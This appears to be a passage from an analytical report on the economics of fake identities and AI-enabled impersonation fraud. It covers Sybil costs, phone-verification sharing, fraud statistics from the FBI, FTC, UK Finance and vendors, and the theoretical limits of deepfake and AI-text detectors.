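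World also shows how users can depend on a private issuer. Several governments have restricted its data collection, though some have since lifted the restrictions. The company behind it laid off staff in June 2026, according to TechSpot's *Sam Altman's other startup is laying off workers* (2026). A month later, the World Foundation raised $52.5 million, according to PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026). If a private issuer ran out of money, its users could be unable to renew or recover their credentials. A government issuer is less likely to close but has more power over its citizens.

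### Why cheap names cause trouble

Some online communities don't want any issuer. But in 2002, the computer scientist John Douceur showed that a system without a logically centralized authority to vouch for identities can't prevent Sybil attacks, except under unrealistic assumptions about participants' resources and coordination (as summarized in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, Prost 2026).

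A system without an authority can distinguish participants only by their messages. It can require each identity to do some work, but a computer ten times as powerful as the weakest honest one can do the work of ten identities. The system also has to test every identity at the same time. Otherwise, one computer can do the work for any number of identities, one after another.

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick found that when people can replace their names for free, a community has to distrust newcomers, because any of them may be an old cheat with a new name. Suppose an online seller can cheat a buyer out of $100 and then start again under a new name. To make this unprofitable, the marketplace must ensure that a new name costs every newcomer, including honest ones, at least $100, either as a fee or as business lost while the newcomer earns trust.

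Friedman and Resnick proposed a name that is free but impossible to replace, and showed how to create one with standard cryptography. Ana's forum pseudonym is one example. Renting makes this solution weaker but still useful. If a cheat can rent a fresh credential for $30, the marketplace needs to impose $70 of other costs on newcomers instead of $100.

### When several accounts share one phone number

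Instead of a credential or an entry fee, most services ask for something that costs money, usually a phone number, and assume that each account requires a new one. In *Identity Amortization*, Maleki and colleagues calculate how wrong this assumption can be.

Let K be the price of a resource that can serve m accounts, and c the cost that each account needs for itself. Accounts with their own resource cost K + c each. If the accounts share and use the resource fully, each costs K/m + c. Sharing therefore reduces the cost to this fraction of the original:

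**(K/m + c) / (K + c)**

At published prices from 2013–2014, a SIM card cost 14 to 42 cents and a single verification code cost 14 cents. Each account also needed an email address and a solved CAPTCHA, which together cost 0.57 cents. Maleki and colleagues assume that one SIM card serves five accounts, because earlier researchers found that 58% of abusive Google accounts used a phone number linked to at least five accounts.

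| How the impersonator verifies 60 accounts | Total | Per account |
|---|---|---|
| One number or code for each | $8.74 | 14.6 cents |
| 12 SIM cards at 14 cents | $2.02 | 3.4 cents |
| 12 SIM cards at 42 cents | $5.38 | 9.0 cents |

With the cheaper SIM card, the formula gives (14/5 + 0.57) / (14 + 0.57) = 0.23, so a defender who assumes one phone number per account overestimates the cost by a factor of 4.3. With the more expensive card, the factor is 1.6. The simple formula doesn't give this second figure, because someone who wants only one account would buy a 14-cent code instead of a 42-cent card.

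Market prices from the time are consistent with this. The cheapest phone-verified Google accounts sold for 8.5 cents, less than the 14.6 cents it cost to verify one separately, so sellers were evidently sharing numbers or using something cheaper, such as free internet phone numbers. When Maleki and colleagues substituted recent US and British code prices from the Cambridge index, the factor ranged from 1.2 to 4.3. That calculation still uses the old SIM prices, so it gives only a rough idea of current costs.

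If SIM cards cost 42 cents, charging a cent more per code raises the price for honest users but not for impersonators, because impersonators buy SIM cards. Limiting each number to three accounts raises the cost of the 60 accounts from $5.38 back to $8.74, at no extra cost to an honest person with one account. But the limit inconveniences families who share a phone, and the service has to record which accounts use which number.

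Services sometimes loosen such limits for good reasons. Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, relies on volunteer computers called relays. In 2023, it raised the limit on relays per internet address from two to eight. To run a quarter of the relays that act as directories for hidden websites, an attacker would have needed 469 addresses before the change and 118 after. Maleki and colleagues estimate that the change made this attack 8% to 72% cheaper, depending on how much an address costs compared with running a relay. There is no evidence that anyone took advantage of the change.

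### Entry price and upkeep

An entry price also matters less the longer an account survives. A 26-cent phone verification costs 0.7 cents a month if the account lasts three years. An impersonator can build up accounts slowly and use them all at once.

*Beyond Identity Creation*, a November 2026 paper from the same group, studies recurring charges. Maleki and colleagues say a defense has a "bilinear Sybil cost" if keeping s identities active for T periods costs at least sT/A. Costs are measured in units of what one honest participant spends in one period, and A is the impersonator's efficiency advantage. If A is 1, a thousand fake accounts cost at least as much to maintain as a thousand honest ones.

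A monthly fee meets this definition. At $1 a month, a thousand accounts cost $12,000 a year. But each honest user also pays $12 a year, and Adler and colleagues point out that this is hardest on people with low incomes. Payment can also link an account to its owner's bank details.

Maleki and colleagues propose requiring computing time for each identity instead. Every hour, each identity's computer receives a new puzzle and has about ten seconds to solve it. The puzzle is a long series of steps that must run one after another, so extra processors can't speed it up. It depends on the identity and on a random number published that hour, so nobody can reuse an answer for another identity or prepare it in advance. Everyone has the same deadline, so one processor can't work through thousands of identities in turn.

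The group estimates that A would be 2 to 8 for ordinary processors and about 28 for a hypothetical specialized chip. For Bitcoin's puzzles, a specialized chip has an advantage of about 65 million. The next table shows how much of a network with 10,000 honest participants an attacker could control, assuming A is 7 for the proposed scheme.

| What each identity must send | Attacker's hardware | Attacker's share of identities |
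|---|---|---|
| A signed message | One processor core | 89% |
| Answer to a Bitcoin-style puzzle | One graphics card | 26% |
| Answer to a step-by-step puzzle | One processor core | 0.07% |
| Answer to a step-by-step puzzle | 1,000 processor cores | 41% |

The scheme makes it hard to run many identities at the same moment. A million would need about 143,000 cores every hour. But the minimum cost is only about half a cent per identity per month. Renting the cores just for the ten-second periods would raise that to about three cents, because cloud companies charge for at least a minute. The scheme might protect a network of computers like Tor, but it would not deter someone who pays $3 for a fake citizen, and it does not show that a human is involved. Maleki and colleagues also did not test phones, which most people would use.

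A service can create an upkeep cost more simply by finding and deleting fake accounts. If it deletes half of them each month, an impersonator who replaces them spends an average of 13 cents per account per month on phone numbers, 18 times the 0.7 cents above. Honest users pay nothing unless the service deletes their accounts by mistake. Deletion works best with personhood credentials, because the impersonator then has to find another person rather than another phone number.

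### Tasks that only people can do

*Human Challenge Oracle* (Maleki, Sainz and Legarda, 2026) also proposes making each identity require human attention, by giving every account a short task at regular intervals with a deadline of seconds. If only people can do the tasks, and each person can do only a few in the time allowed, the number of workers needed will always grow in proportion to the number of fake accounts.

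The scheme depends on some tasks remaining hard for AI. The researchers tested this assumption with 30 people and publicly available AI models that can interpret images.

| Task | People who succeeded | AI success | Average time for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a distorted picture | 92% | 12% | 6 seconds |
| Solve a short reasoning problem | 85% | 18% | 12 seconds |
| Read a random phrase aloud, or move as asked | 100% | About 0% | 8 seconds |
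| Follow a moving target | 95% | About 0% | 15 seconds |

These results only weakly support the assumption. The models worked through their standard interfaces, without adaptation to the tasks. On the first two tasks they took about 20 seconds on average, and slowness alone caused many of their failures. A faster model or connection might remove much of the gap.

The near-zero scores are even weaker evidence of what an impersonator could do. A model that only reads images and writes text can't read a random phrase aloud, but a $5 voice service can. In the Brno experiment, live face swaps followed random instructions to move, and the look of the video usually gave them away. Ordinary tracking software can probably follow a moving target without advanced AI. Maleki and colleagues did not test attackers with custom tools, and they call their results illustrative. They accept that services would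 have to replace tasks as AI learned to do them, but that works only if another suitable task always exists.

Even if the assumption held, the checks might cost honest users more than impersonators. Suppose each account has to complete one 15-second task a day, or seven and a half minutes a month. An impersonator could hire a worker at $5 an hour to do this for 63 cents, while an honest user whose time is worth $20 an hour would lose $2.50 worth of time. With a 95% success rate and no retries, an honest user would also have a 79% chance of failing at least once in a 30-day month.

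## What do fraud statistics show so far?

Reported fraud losses in the United States are rising, but they rose faster in percentage terms just before cheap generative AI became available than they have since. In Britain, where criminals can buy the same AI tools, total losses in 2025 were only 6% higher than in 2020. These figures don't prove that AI has done little harm, because official statistics rarely record whether a fraud involved AI. Companies that sell identity checks do record this and report steep rises, but they count only the fakes they catch. None of these sources reports how many fakes get through per genuine user, the number that would help most in judging the cost gap.

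### The FBI's $893 million

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports from victims of online crime. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts $20.877 billion in losses, 26% more than in 2024, from just over a million complaints. It is the first IC3 annual report to total the complaints that mention AI. There were 22,364 of these (2% of the total), with losses of $893 million (4% of all losses).

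A complaint counts as "AI related" if it mentions artificial intelligence. This definition can miss cases where the victim didn't notice the AI and include cases where AI had nothing to do with the loss. The shares for individual crimes suggest that both happen.

| Type of crime | All losses | Losses where the complaint mentions AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | $8,649m | $632m | 7.3% |
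| Business email compromise | $3,047m | $30m | 1.0% |
| Tech support scams | $2,135m | $19m | 0.9% |
| Romance and family-emergency scams | $929m | $19m | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798m | $7m | 0.9% |
| Copyright and counterfeiting | $27m | $10m | 38% |

In business email compromise, a criminal typically poses as a boss or supplier and asks for a payment. Language models write such emails well and cost almost nothing, so criminals probably used them in more than 1% of these losses. But an employee who receives a polite, well-spelled email can't tell whether a person or a language model wrote it. Similarly, a grandparent may never learn that the voice on the phone was a clone.

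The copyright row shows the opposite error. Its $10 million comes from only 63 complaints, some of which were probably about AI copying the complainant's work. Errors in the investment scam category matter more because it makes up 71% of the $893 million. Someone who put their savings into a fictitious "AI trading program" would mention AI in their complaint even if a person had typed every message. And where a scammer did use AI, the victim might have paid without it.

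Investment losses as a whole exceeded $8 billion, which the FBI takes as a sign that many victims don't realize how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the gap between total investment losses and those reported as involving AI would look the same if most investment scammers didn't use AI. In the trade press, SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) goes further and calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling", which would be right only if AI had caused the loss in every complaint that mentioned AI.

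The average loss was about $39,900 for complaints that mentioned AI and $20,700 for all complaints, but most of the difference comes from the mix of crimes. Investment scams, which cause very large losses, were 19% of the AI complaints but only 7% of the total. Without investment scams, the averages are $14,500 and $13,100.

The AI count is too new to show a trend. Total losses rose by about $4.3 billion in 2025. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million in losses, which would be only about a fifth of that increase even if there had been no such losses the year before. The rest would have come from complaints that didn't mention AI, though AI may have played a role in some of them.

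Some of the harm never appears as a loss. For instance, the FBI sees little direct loss from fake job applicants because the applicants generally seem to want access to company networks.

### Growth before and after cheap generative AI

Even if victims can't say whether AI was involved, its effect might still appear in the fraud totals. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and convincing voice clones became cheap soon afterwards, so the end of 2022 is a reasonable dividing line for comparing the totals.

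| Period | Losses reported to the FBI | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2020 | About $1 billion to $4.2 billion | About 32% |
| 2020 to 2022 | $4.2 billion to $10.3 billion | 57% |
| 2022 to 2025 | $10.3 billion to $20.9 billion | 27% |

Percentage growth has been slower since 2022 than in either earlier period. The annual rise in dollars, not adjusted for inflation, was slightly larger after 2022 ($3.5 billion) than in the two years before ($3.1 billion).

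This is weak evidence about AI in either direction. The pandemic moved a lot of life online in 2020 and 2021, and cryptocurrency gave scammers a way to collect payments that banks can't easily reverse. Complaints involving cryptocurrency made up $11.4 billion of losses in 2025, more than half the total. Without AI, growth might have slowed even more. Still, anyone who argues that AI has caused an explosion of fraud has to explain why losses grew faster before AI arrived.

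Losses have changed very differently across types of crime. Business email compromise, where a deepfaked executive would be most useful, cost $2.95 billion in 2023, $2.77 billion in 2024 and $3.05 billion in 2025, a rise of 3% in two years. Losses to government impersonation nearly doubled in 2025, from $406 million to $798 million, and the number of complaints rose by 87%. Synthetic voices or fluent chatbots could have contributed to that increase, but so could better lists of phone numbers.

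The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) collects consumers' reports of all kinds of fraud. AARP, an organization for older Americans, points out that the FTC's figures overlap with the FBI's, so adding them would count some fraud twice. Losses reported to the FTC rose from $12.5 billion in 2024 to $15.9 billion in 2025. The number of fraud reports rose from 2.6 million to 3 million, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Sounds Alarm as Imposter Scams Steal $3.5 Billion*.

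Losses to imposter scams, in which someone poses as a bank, an official or another trusted party, have grown more slowly than other consumer fraud losses. Total losses have quintupled since 2020 (PYMNTS, *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*), while losses to imposters nearly tripled over the same period, to $3.5 billion (Digital Watch, *US FTC reveals record losses from imposter scams in 2025*, 2026). These figures imply that imposters' share of losses fell from roughly a third to 22%. The category is an imperfect measure of impersonation, since losses to an invented investment adviser may be counted under investments instead.

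The rise in losses reported to the FTC may also have causes other than AI. The FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher than in 2020* (2026) points to social media as a place where scammers find victims. In The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, an FTC official attributes part of the latest rise to more people losing $100,000 or more. A single $100,000 loss adds as much to the total as 200 losses of $500.

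### Why Britain looks different

British banks report fraud to their trade body, UK Finance, which counts a case only if someone lost money. Its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) is therefore one of the few sources that count successful frauds. The report separates *unauthorised* fraud, in which a criminal moves the money, from *authorised* fraud, in which a criminal tricks the victim into sending it.

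| Losses | 2020 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised | £784m | £727m | £703m |
| Authorised | £421m | £485m | £576m |
| Total | £1,205m | £1,212m | £1,280m |

The British total rose by 6% in five years, while losses reported to the FBI rose fivefold. Part of the gap comes from what each body counts. The FBI accepts any victim's account of a loss, including cryptocurrency that never passed through a bank. A growing number of people may also have heard of its website. AI models are available in both countries at about the same price, so the cost of a fake is unlikely to explain the difference between the two trends.

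Losses have fallen for the crimes that depend most directly on impersonation. Losses to people posing as bank staff or police fell to £55.5 million in 2025, the lowest since 2020. Fraud by people posing as chief executives cost £5.6 million, the lowest since 2021. Telephone banking fraud, the obvious use for a cloned voice, fell by 53% to £7.9 million, the lowest figure UK Finance has ever reported. UK Finance partly credits software that recognizes customers' voices, but also notes that fewer people bank by phone.

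Losses to investment scams rose by 40% to £221.5 million and losses to romance scams by 23% to £39.2 million, both records. Lowering the cost of conversation should help these scammers most, because they have to keep a victim's trust for weeks or months. A romance scam involves 9.7 payments on average. These increases therefore fit the idea that AI has made it cheaper to persuade people over long periods.

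It fits other explanations just as well. Banks now check whether the name on an account matches the name the customer typed. This catches a thief posing as a solicitor but not a "friend" whom the victim means to pay, so criminals may have moved to scams that the check doesn't stop. UK Finance also warns that victims can take years to recognize an investment or romance scam, so many of the cases it logged in 2025 began earlier.

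Third-party application fraud, in which a criminal uses stolen or fake documents to open a card account in someone else's name, is a small category but especially relevant to remote onboarding. There were 28,203 successful cases in 2018, 16,687 in 2022, 24,407 in 2024 and 21,141 in 2025. The number rose by almost half between 2022 and 2024, the first two years of cheap generative AI, then fell by 13% without having returned to its 2018 level. These figures exclude invented people unless the criminal used a real person's name, and a bank may mistake an invented customer's unpaid debt for an ordinary bad debt.

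UK Finance also publishes the value of unauthorised fraud that banks stopped, so the share that succeeded can be calculated. By value, 33% of attempted fraud succeeded in 2020, 38% in 2022 and 30% in 2025. This share is the closest figure in the official data to p, the chance that an attack succeeds, and its fall since 2022 favors defenders. But nearly all of these cases involve card payments, often with stolen card details that need no synthetic persona. The value stopped may also include legitimate payments that banks blocked by mistake.

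### Invented people in the Cifas database

Cifas, a British nonprofit, runs a shared database in which nearly 800 organizations record suspected fraud. Its count includes cases that members stopped, so it mixes attempts with successes. Biometric Update's *Cifas reveals 'staggering' identity fraud rates for UK, Entrust examines global trends* (2025) reports that members filed about 250,000 cases of identity fraud in 2024. Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026) reports that the number fell by 3% to just over 242,000 in 2025, while the total for all types of fraud reached a record. Cifas' director of intelligence attributed the rising total partly to better reporting.

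Identity fraud rose by 9% in the first half of 2026, to nearly 130,000 cases, according to Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* (2026) reports that filings for "false identity" fell by 35%, mainly in banking and telecoms, while impersonation using a victim's real address rose by 12%.

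Cifas nevertheless describes growing concern about synthetic identities. That concern could be justified despite the 35% drop, because a database of suspected fraud contains only the invented people whom someone suspected. The data can't show whether criminals gave up on inventing people, perhaps because stolen identities work better, or whether the invented identities became good enough to avoid suspicion.

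Two other changes in early 2026 fit the earlier finding that impersonators use whatever is cheapest. Cases of SIM swapping, in which a thief gets a phone company to move the victim's number to a new SIM card, rose by 402%. The swap lets the thief receive the victim's security codes without having to fool a camera. Cases linked to money mules rose by 69%, to more than 13,000. If mules are becoming easier to recruit, that would affect a thief's costs more than cheaper fake faces would, because the payout route made up 87% of the estimated bulk cost of a persona that can steal. However, some of the rise may come from Cifas members learning to use a new category for mules that Cifas introduced in 2025.

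### A detection is a fake that failed

Companies that sell identity checks see far more fakes than any public body. They can also examine the image itself, so they don't depend on victims to notice that AI was used. But their figures have a different weakness, which a hypothetical company illustrates.

| | Attempts | Share caught | Fakes caught | Fakes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 500 |
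| Second year, if the detector improves | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 100 |
| Second year, if the fakes improve | 2,000 | 25% | 500 | 1,500 |

If the detector improves, the vendor can truthfully announce an 80% rise in deepfakes, even though only a fifth as many get through. Three times as many get through if the fakes improve instead, but the vendor has no rise to announce. A vendor will also catch more fakes when it signs up new customers, even if criminals behave the same way as before.

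The most widely quoted figures come from Entrust, which sells document and selfie checks. Its November 2024 report found that deepfakes made up 40% of biometric fraud, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfake attacks now occur every five minutes*. In November 2025, Entrust's *2026 Identity Fraud Report* linked them to one in five biometric fraud attempts, half the earlier share. Yet the number of deepfaked selfies rose by 58%, according to Biometric Update's *Protect every layer of identity to thwart deepfake injection attacks*. If Entrust used the same definitions throughout, biometric fraud as a whole must have roughly tripled in a year.

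In November 2026, Entrust's *The Professionalization of Fraud* reported that deepfake detections had risen by 165%, to one every three minutes, or about 175,000 a year. That implies about 66,000 a year before the rise, or one every eight minutes. But the 2024 edition had already reported one every five minutes, or about 105,000 a year. If the figures are comparable, detections fell by 37% and then more than doubled, for a total rise of 67% over two years. A 37% fall is hard to reconcile with the 58% rise in deepfaked selfies, so Entrust may have changed what it counts.

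The number of attacks can grow much faster than the rate per session checked. Entrust reports that the volume of injection attacks grew by 224% in 2026 and their rate by 40%. If both figures describe the same data, the company must have checked about 2.3 times as many sessions as the year before, which would account for most of the 224% increase. If its deepfake figures cover the same sessions, the deepfake rate would have risen by about 15% rather than 165%.

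The rate of suspected injection attacks also rose in a jump rather than steadily. In Entrust's monthly figures, published in 2025, it went from about 0.16% to 0.3% of checks in the spring of 2024, then stood at 0.37% that September and 0.29% in August 2025. The reported 40% annual rise came from comparing the year after the jump with the year that included it.

The rate of document forgery is falling. Entrust found fraud in 2.5% of documents in 2026, the lowest rate in the eight years of its report. Digital forgeries, in which someone edits an image of a document, fell from 57.5% of document fraud in 2024 to 28.4% in 2026, even though image models became much better at such edits over that period. Physical counterfeits rose from 32% to 61%. Entrust argues that fraud has become rarer but more skilled, citing a rise in fakes of medium sophistication from about 2% to 39% of the total in a single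 year. A change this abrupt might partly reflect a new way of grading fakes.

The two latest editions also give conflicting figures for past years. The 2025 edition reports an average fraud rate of 3.1% for 2024, higher than in previous years. The 2026 edition reports that document fraud has fallen by 44% in two years and by 58% from a peak in 2021, which implies rates of about 4.5% in 2024 and 6% in 2021. The two may use different definitions, but comparing the headline figures from each year doesn't give a reliable trend.

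### Comparing the vendors

Persona found AI-generated content in nearly one in four fraudulent selfies in the first half of 2026. This is close to Entrust's one in five but doesn't confirm it, because the companies define deepfakes differently and have different customers. Only Entrust includes invented faces. Crypto firms accounted for 60% of the deepfakes in Entrust's 2025 edition, so a vendor with fewer crypto clients would probably see fewer deepfakes.

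BioCatch, which sells software that looks for suspicious behavior in bank accounts, contributed to the foreword of the UK Finance report. It saw 62% more scam attempts across nine British institutions in 2025, while confirmed cases of authorised fraud rose by 7% across the whole industry. If both counts covered the same scams, which they don't, an attempt would have been about a third less likely to succeed than the year before. Even so, the difference shows that treating a rise in attempts as a rise in victims is misleading.

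| Figure | Source | Out of what | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes in 1 in 5 biometric frauds | Entrust, 2025 | Suspected biometric frauds | Mix of detected attempts |
| Deepfakes up 165% | Entrust, 2026 | No denominator | Detections |
| AI content in nearly 1 in 4 fraudulent selfies | Persona, 2026 | Fraudulent selfies identified | Mix of detected attempts |
| Scam attempts up 62% | BioCatch, 2025 | No denominator | Detected attempts |

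None of these figures measures how many attempts succeeded. A share such as one in five can also change because other kinds of attack become more or less common. If criminals stop holding printed photos up to cameras, the deepfake share will rise even if the number of deepfakes does not.

All of these companies profit when customers worry about fakes and believe that software can stop them. That doesn't make their data false, but it is a reason to examine how they present it. Entrust's 2026 edition opens with the fall in document fraud, then warns that attacks are getting more sophisticated. Its chapter on deepfakes begins with the 165% rise in detections but gives no rate for deepfakes. The 2025 edition cites a fraud rate below 0.1% as evidence that the company's own active liveness check works. A low rate could mean that the check deters impersonators, that few tried, or that the software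 didn't notice them.

The fraud counts look much less alarming as a share of all verifications. Entrust did more than a billion verifications in the year to September 2025. If it still does as many, 175,000 detected deepfakes would be at most one in 5,700. In the earlier worked example, a stricter check paid for itself only if a bank saw at least one fake attempt for every 30 genuine users. Detected deepfakes are far below that rate on average, though a crypto exchange may see far more of them. Document fraud of all kinds comes much closer, at one in 40.

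### The $148 billion estimate

Victims report only some of their losses, so the true totals must be higher than the FBI's. The Consumer Federation of America, a campaign group that is suing Meta over scam advertisements, estimates in *The Scam Economy* (2026) that the true cost of online scams and crimes in 2025 was $148.2 billion, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud.

Both numbers are FBI figures multiplied by 7.1. The multiplier comes from a 2017 government survey in which about 14% of financial fraud victims reported the crime to law enforcement (1 divided by 0.14 is about 7.1).

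This assumes that unreported losses are as large, on average, as reported ones, but people seem more likely to go to the police over $50,000 than over $500. Suppose 90 victims lose $500 each and 10% of them report it, while ten victims lose $50,000 each and half of them report it. Then 14 of the 100 victims report, as in the survey. They lost $254,500 of the $545,000 total, so the right multiplier is 2.1. With that multiplier, the FBI's total would become $45 billion instead of $148 billion.

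Other errors push the estimate the other way. Someone who reports a fraud to the local police hasn't necessarily told the FBI's complaint center, and the Consumer Federation of America mentions studies with reporting rates of only 4% to 5%, which would mean multiplying the FBI figure by 20 to 25. The survey also covered individuals, but the FBI's total includes $3 billion from business email compromise, and companies may report at different rates. This method can narrow the estimate only to roughly two to twenty times the FBI figure.

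Applying a multiplier for unreported fraud adds no information about AI. Multiplying the FBI's figures by the same number leaves AI's share of losses at 4.3% and the growth in total losses at 26%. The more serious undercount of AI fraud comes from victims who report a fraud but don't know that the voice or face was synthetic, and the multiplier doesn't correct for that. The $6.3 billion is also part of the $148.2 billion, because the FBI applies its AI label to complaints already in the total. The Consumer Federation of America's press release, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), wrongly says that AI-enabled fraud "added another" $6.3 billion.

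### The number nobody publishes

The harm from fakes is the last term in the formula for the cost per genuine user, v + rL + apH. Fraud statistics give only partial information about this term, and they don't give ap, the number of successful fakes per genuine user. Loss totals resemble apH summed over every user, but they don't give the number of users, and they include many frauds that involve no synthetic persona. Vendors' detection counts depend on a, the number of attempted fakes per genuine user, but leave out the fakes that succeed, which are needed to calculate p, the success rate.

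The British figures for card applications come closest to a direct measure of what fakes cost honest customers. The 21,141 successful frauds in 2025 cost £16.1 million, or about £760 each. If British issuers opened ten million card accounts that year (a made-up figure), there was about one successful fraud per 470 accounts, and fraud cost £1.61 per account. A direct measure would need the real number of applications for each year and a record of which ones used synthetic media.

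A bank could measure its own rate by asking 10,000 randomly chosen, newly accepted customers to verify again in person. At the earlier estimate of $25 per visit, including the customer's time, that would cost $250,000. If five were fake, the rate would be 0.05%, with a 95% range of about 0.02% to 0.12%. At $1,000 of harm each, fakes would cost the bank 50 cents per customer.

A synthetic persona can't attend an appointment, but many busy real people won't either. If 3% of the sample stayed away, the true rate could be between 0.05% and just over 3%, and the bank would have to track down most of the 300 absentees to narrow that range. That work is tedious, and a bank that did it would have little reason to publish an embarrassing result.

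Even a perfect count of successful fakes would leave out the honest people defenders turn away. The 13% fall in fraudulent card applications might be due to better checks, or to stricter ones that also rejected thousands of genuine customers, and UK Finance's loss figures would look the same in both cases.

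## Will more capable AI help impersonators or defenders more?

More capable AI will probably help impersonators more when a defender has to judge a single picture, recording or chat by how it looks or sounds, and when a scam depends on weeks of conversation. It should help defenders more when they can compare many attempts, check the device or delay the payout. Better defenses will also lead some fraudsters to use real people, whom a test for fakes can't catch.

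### The case for impersonators

Detectors rely on differences between fakes and genuine recordings. Companies that make image, voice and video models are trying to remove those differences because film studios and advertisers want realistic faces. Impersonators get the more realistic models almost for free, while defenders have to keep retraining their detectors because they often fail on fakes from newer generators.

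Impersonators can also test their fakes before using them. Someone with a copy of a detector, or of a similar one, can generate a hundred fakes and submit only the one it rates most likely to be genuine. A better detector then helps them choose a better fake. This is possible because the video alone can't establish whether a person is really there.

Once a developer has released a face-swap program for download, nobody can withdraw it or monitor its use. AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, could also take over most of the work of a long scam. Scammers could then run more chats than their workers can handle.

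### The case for defenders

In *Identity in the Age of Deepfakes*, Koch (2025) makes the case for Entrust, where he leads an AI team. He argues that impersonators test a new method on a small scale before using it widely, so a company that checks identities for many clients can notice it early. Impersonators who are rejected adjust the fake and try again, and repeated variations on one face or document stand out. He adds that someone whose highly realistic deepfake fails has little idea what to fix.

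Entrust sells this kind of monitoring, but arithmetic supports the idea. Suppose a bank accepts 5% of fakes, each attempt costs $29, and each new campaign costs $2,000 to set up with fresh devices, document templates and internet addresses. If every rejected attempt has a 2% chance of exposing the whole campaign, the average campaign lasts 53 attempts and gets 2.6 fakes accepted. Each success then costs about $1,340, compared with $580 if the campaign could run forever. Exposing campaigns therefore more than doubles the impersonator's cost per success, even if the bank gets no better at recognizing fake faces.

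However, if an AI agent could set up a new campaign for $100, the cost per success would fall to about $620. How much defenders gain from seeing many attempts therefore depends on how much it costs an impersonator to look like a new customer each time. Phone numbers and real devices may matter more here than faces.

Defenders can also make fraud less profitable by changing the terms of a reward. Koch describes a bitcoin company that offers a $50 voucher for opening an account, so that 1,000 fake accounts earn $50,000 in a few hours. At $29 per attempt, this is profitable only if the company accepts more than 58% of the fakes. Paying the $50 after three months of normal use would make the fraud even less attractive. Honest customers would have to wait, but they wouldn't face another check. A more realistic face wouldn't help an impersonator get paid sooner.

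### A limit on every detector

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) makes the impersonators' argument about shrinking differences precise by proving a limit that applies to any detector, however advanced. The paper is about text, but the proof works for any two sources, including real and fake faces.

The limit depends on the *total variation distance*, or TV, between the distributions of genuine and fake examples. TV is the largest possible gap between the share of fakes with some property and the share of genuine examples with it. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

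"The detector flags it" is one such property. The share of fakes that a detector catches can therefore exceed the share of genuine users it flags by at most TV. If TV is 0.2 and a bank is willing to reject 1% of genuine users, no detector can catch more than 21% of the fakes. Averaging over all possible false-rejection rates gives the limit on AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

**AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2**

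| TV | Highest possible AUC | Most fakes caught when rejecting 1% of genuine users |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

The theorem doesn't show that TV is small or shrinking. Sadasivan and colleagues tested that separately with four sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and found that the larger versions produced text closer to human writing. There are far too many possible texts to measure the distance between full texts, so they sorted words and parts of words into five groups and compared the sequences of groups. This can hide differences but not create them, so the true distances could have been much larger and might not have followed the same trend.

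The inequality can also be used in reverse, to calculate a minimum TV from a detector's results. In the Brno experiment with live face swaps, the full system caught 97.2% of attacks and rejected 11.1% of genuine sessions. Taken at face value, those rates imply a TV of at least 0.86. In the DF26 study, the best detector's AUC rose above 0.93 for three commercial video generators after retraining, which requires a TV of at least 0.63. The Brno sample was small, and neither result covers future tools. Still, they suggest that detectors in 2026 fail more because their training is outdated than because of the mathematical limit.

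TV also depends on what the defender measures. Adding information about the device can increase the TV between real and fake sessions but never reduce it. If the defender checks a signed credential, the TV between genuine and forged signatures is almost 1, however good the face looks. The limit is therefore a strong argument against relying on appearance alone, but a much weaker one against verification in general.

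### When a defender gets many samples

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues reply in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that a defender often has more than one sample. A social media account may have hundreds of posts, and small differences from human writing add up across them.

As a simplified example, suppose 60% of posts by fake accounts and 40% of posts by genuine ones have some harmless feature, such as an unusually tidy structure. The TV for a single post is 0.2. If a forum flags every account with the feature in at least half of its posts, and the posts are independent, the results are:

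| Posts examined | Fake accounts caught | Genuine accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 100 | 98% | 3% |

The number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between the patterns in fake and genuine posts. If better AI halved this difference, with the feature in 55% of fake posts and 45% of genuine ones, the forum would need about 400 posts for the same accuracy. More samples help as long as the two patterns differ, but no number of posts would help if they were identical.

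Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on real text. Giving a simple word-count detector two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUC from 0.73 to 0.97. Rewording the text with another program reduced detection by about 15%, though longer passages still made detection easier. The text generators they used are now old, so the direction of these results matters more than the exact figures.

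Forums, email providers and dating sites can collect many samples from one account, but they have to let it operate in the meantime. That may be acceptable if the first hundred posts do little harm. A bank opening an account usually gets one document and one short video. The video has hundreds of frames, but they show the same face in the same light. Chakraborty and colleagues show that a detector needs more samples when the samples depend on one another, so 300 frames from one video help it far less than 300 separate videos would.

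An impersonator can respond by using each account for only a few posts. The cost of a new account then matters again, and a US phone verification costs only 26 cents. A forum can try to link the accounts through shared devices or internet addresses, but it may also link the separate accounts of family members or students in a dormitory.

Honest people also use AI to write, which may be a more serious problem. Someone who posts in a second language may use a model to correct every sentence. As more people do this, genuine posts become more like machine-written ones, so the total variation distance (TV) between the two falls even if the fakes don't improve. A hundred posts may then show beyond doubt that an account uses AI, but not whether there is a person behind it.

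### What happens when both sides improve

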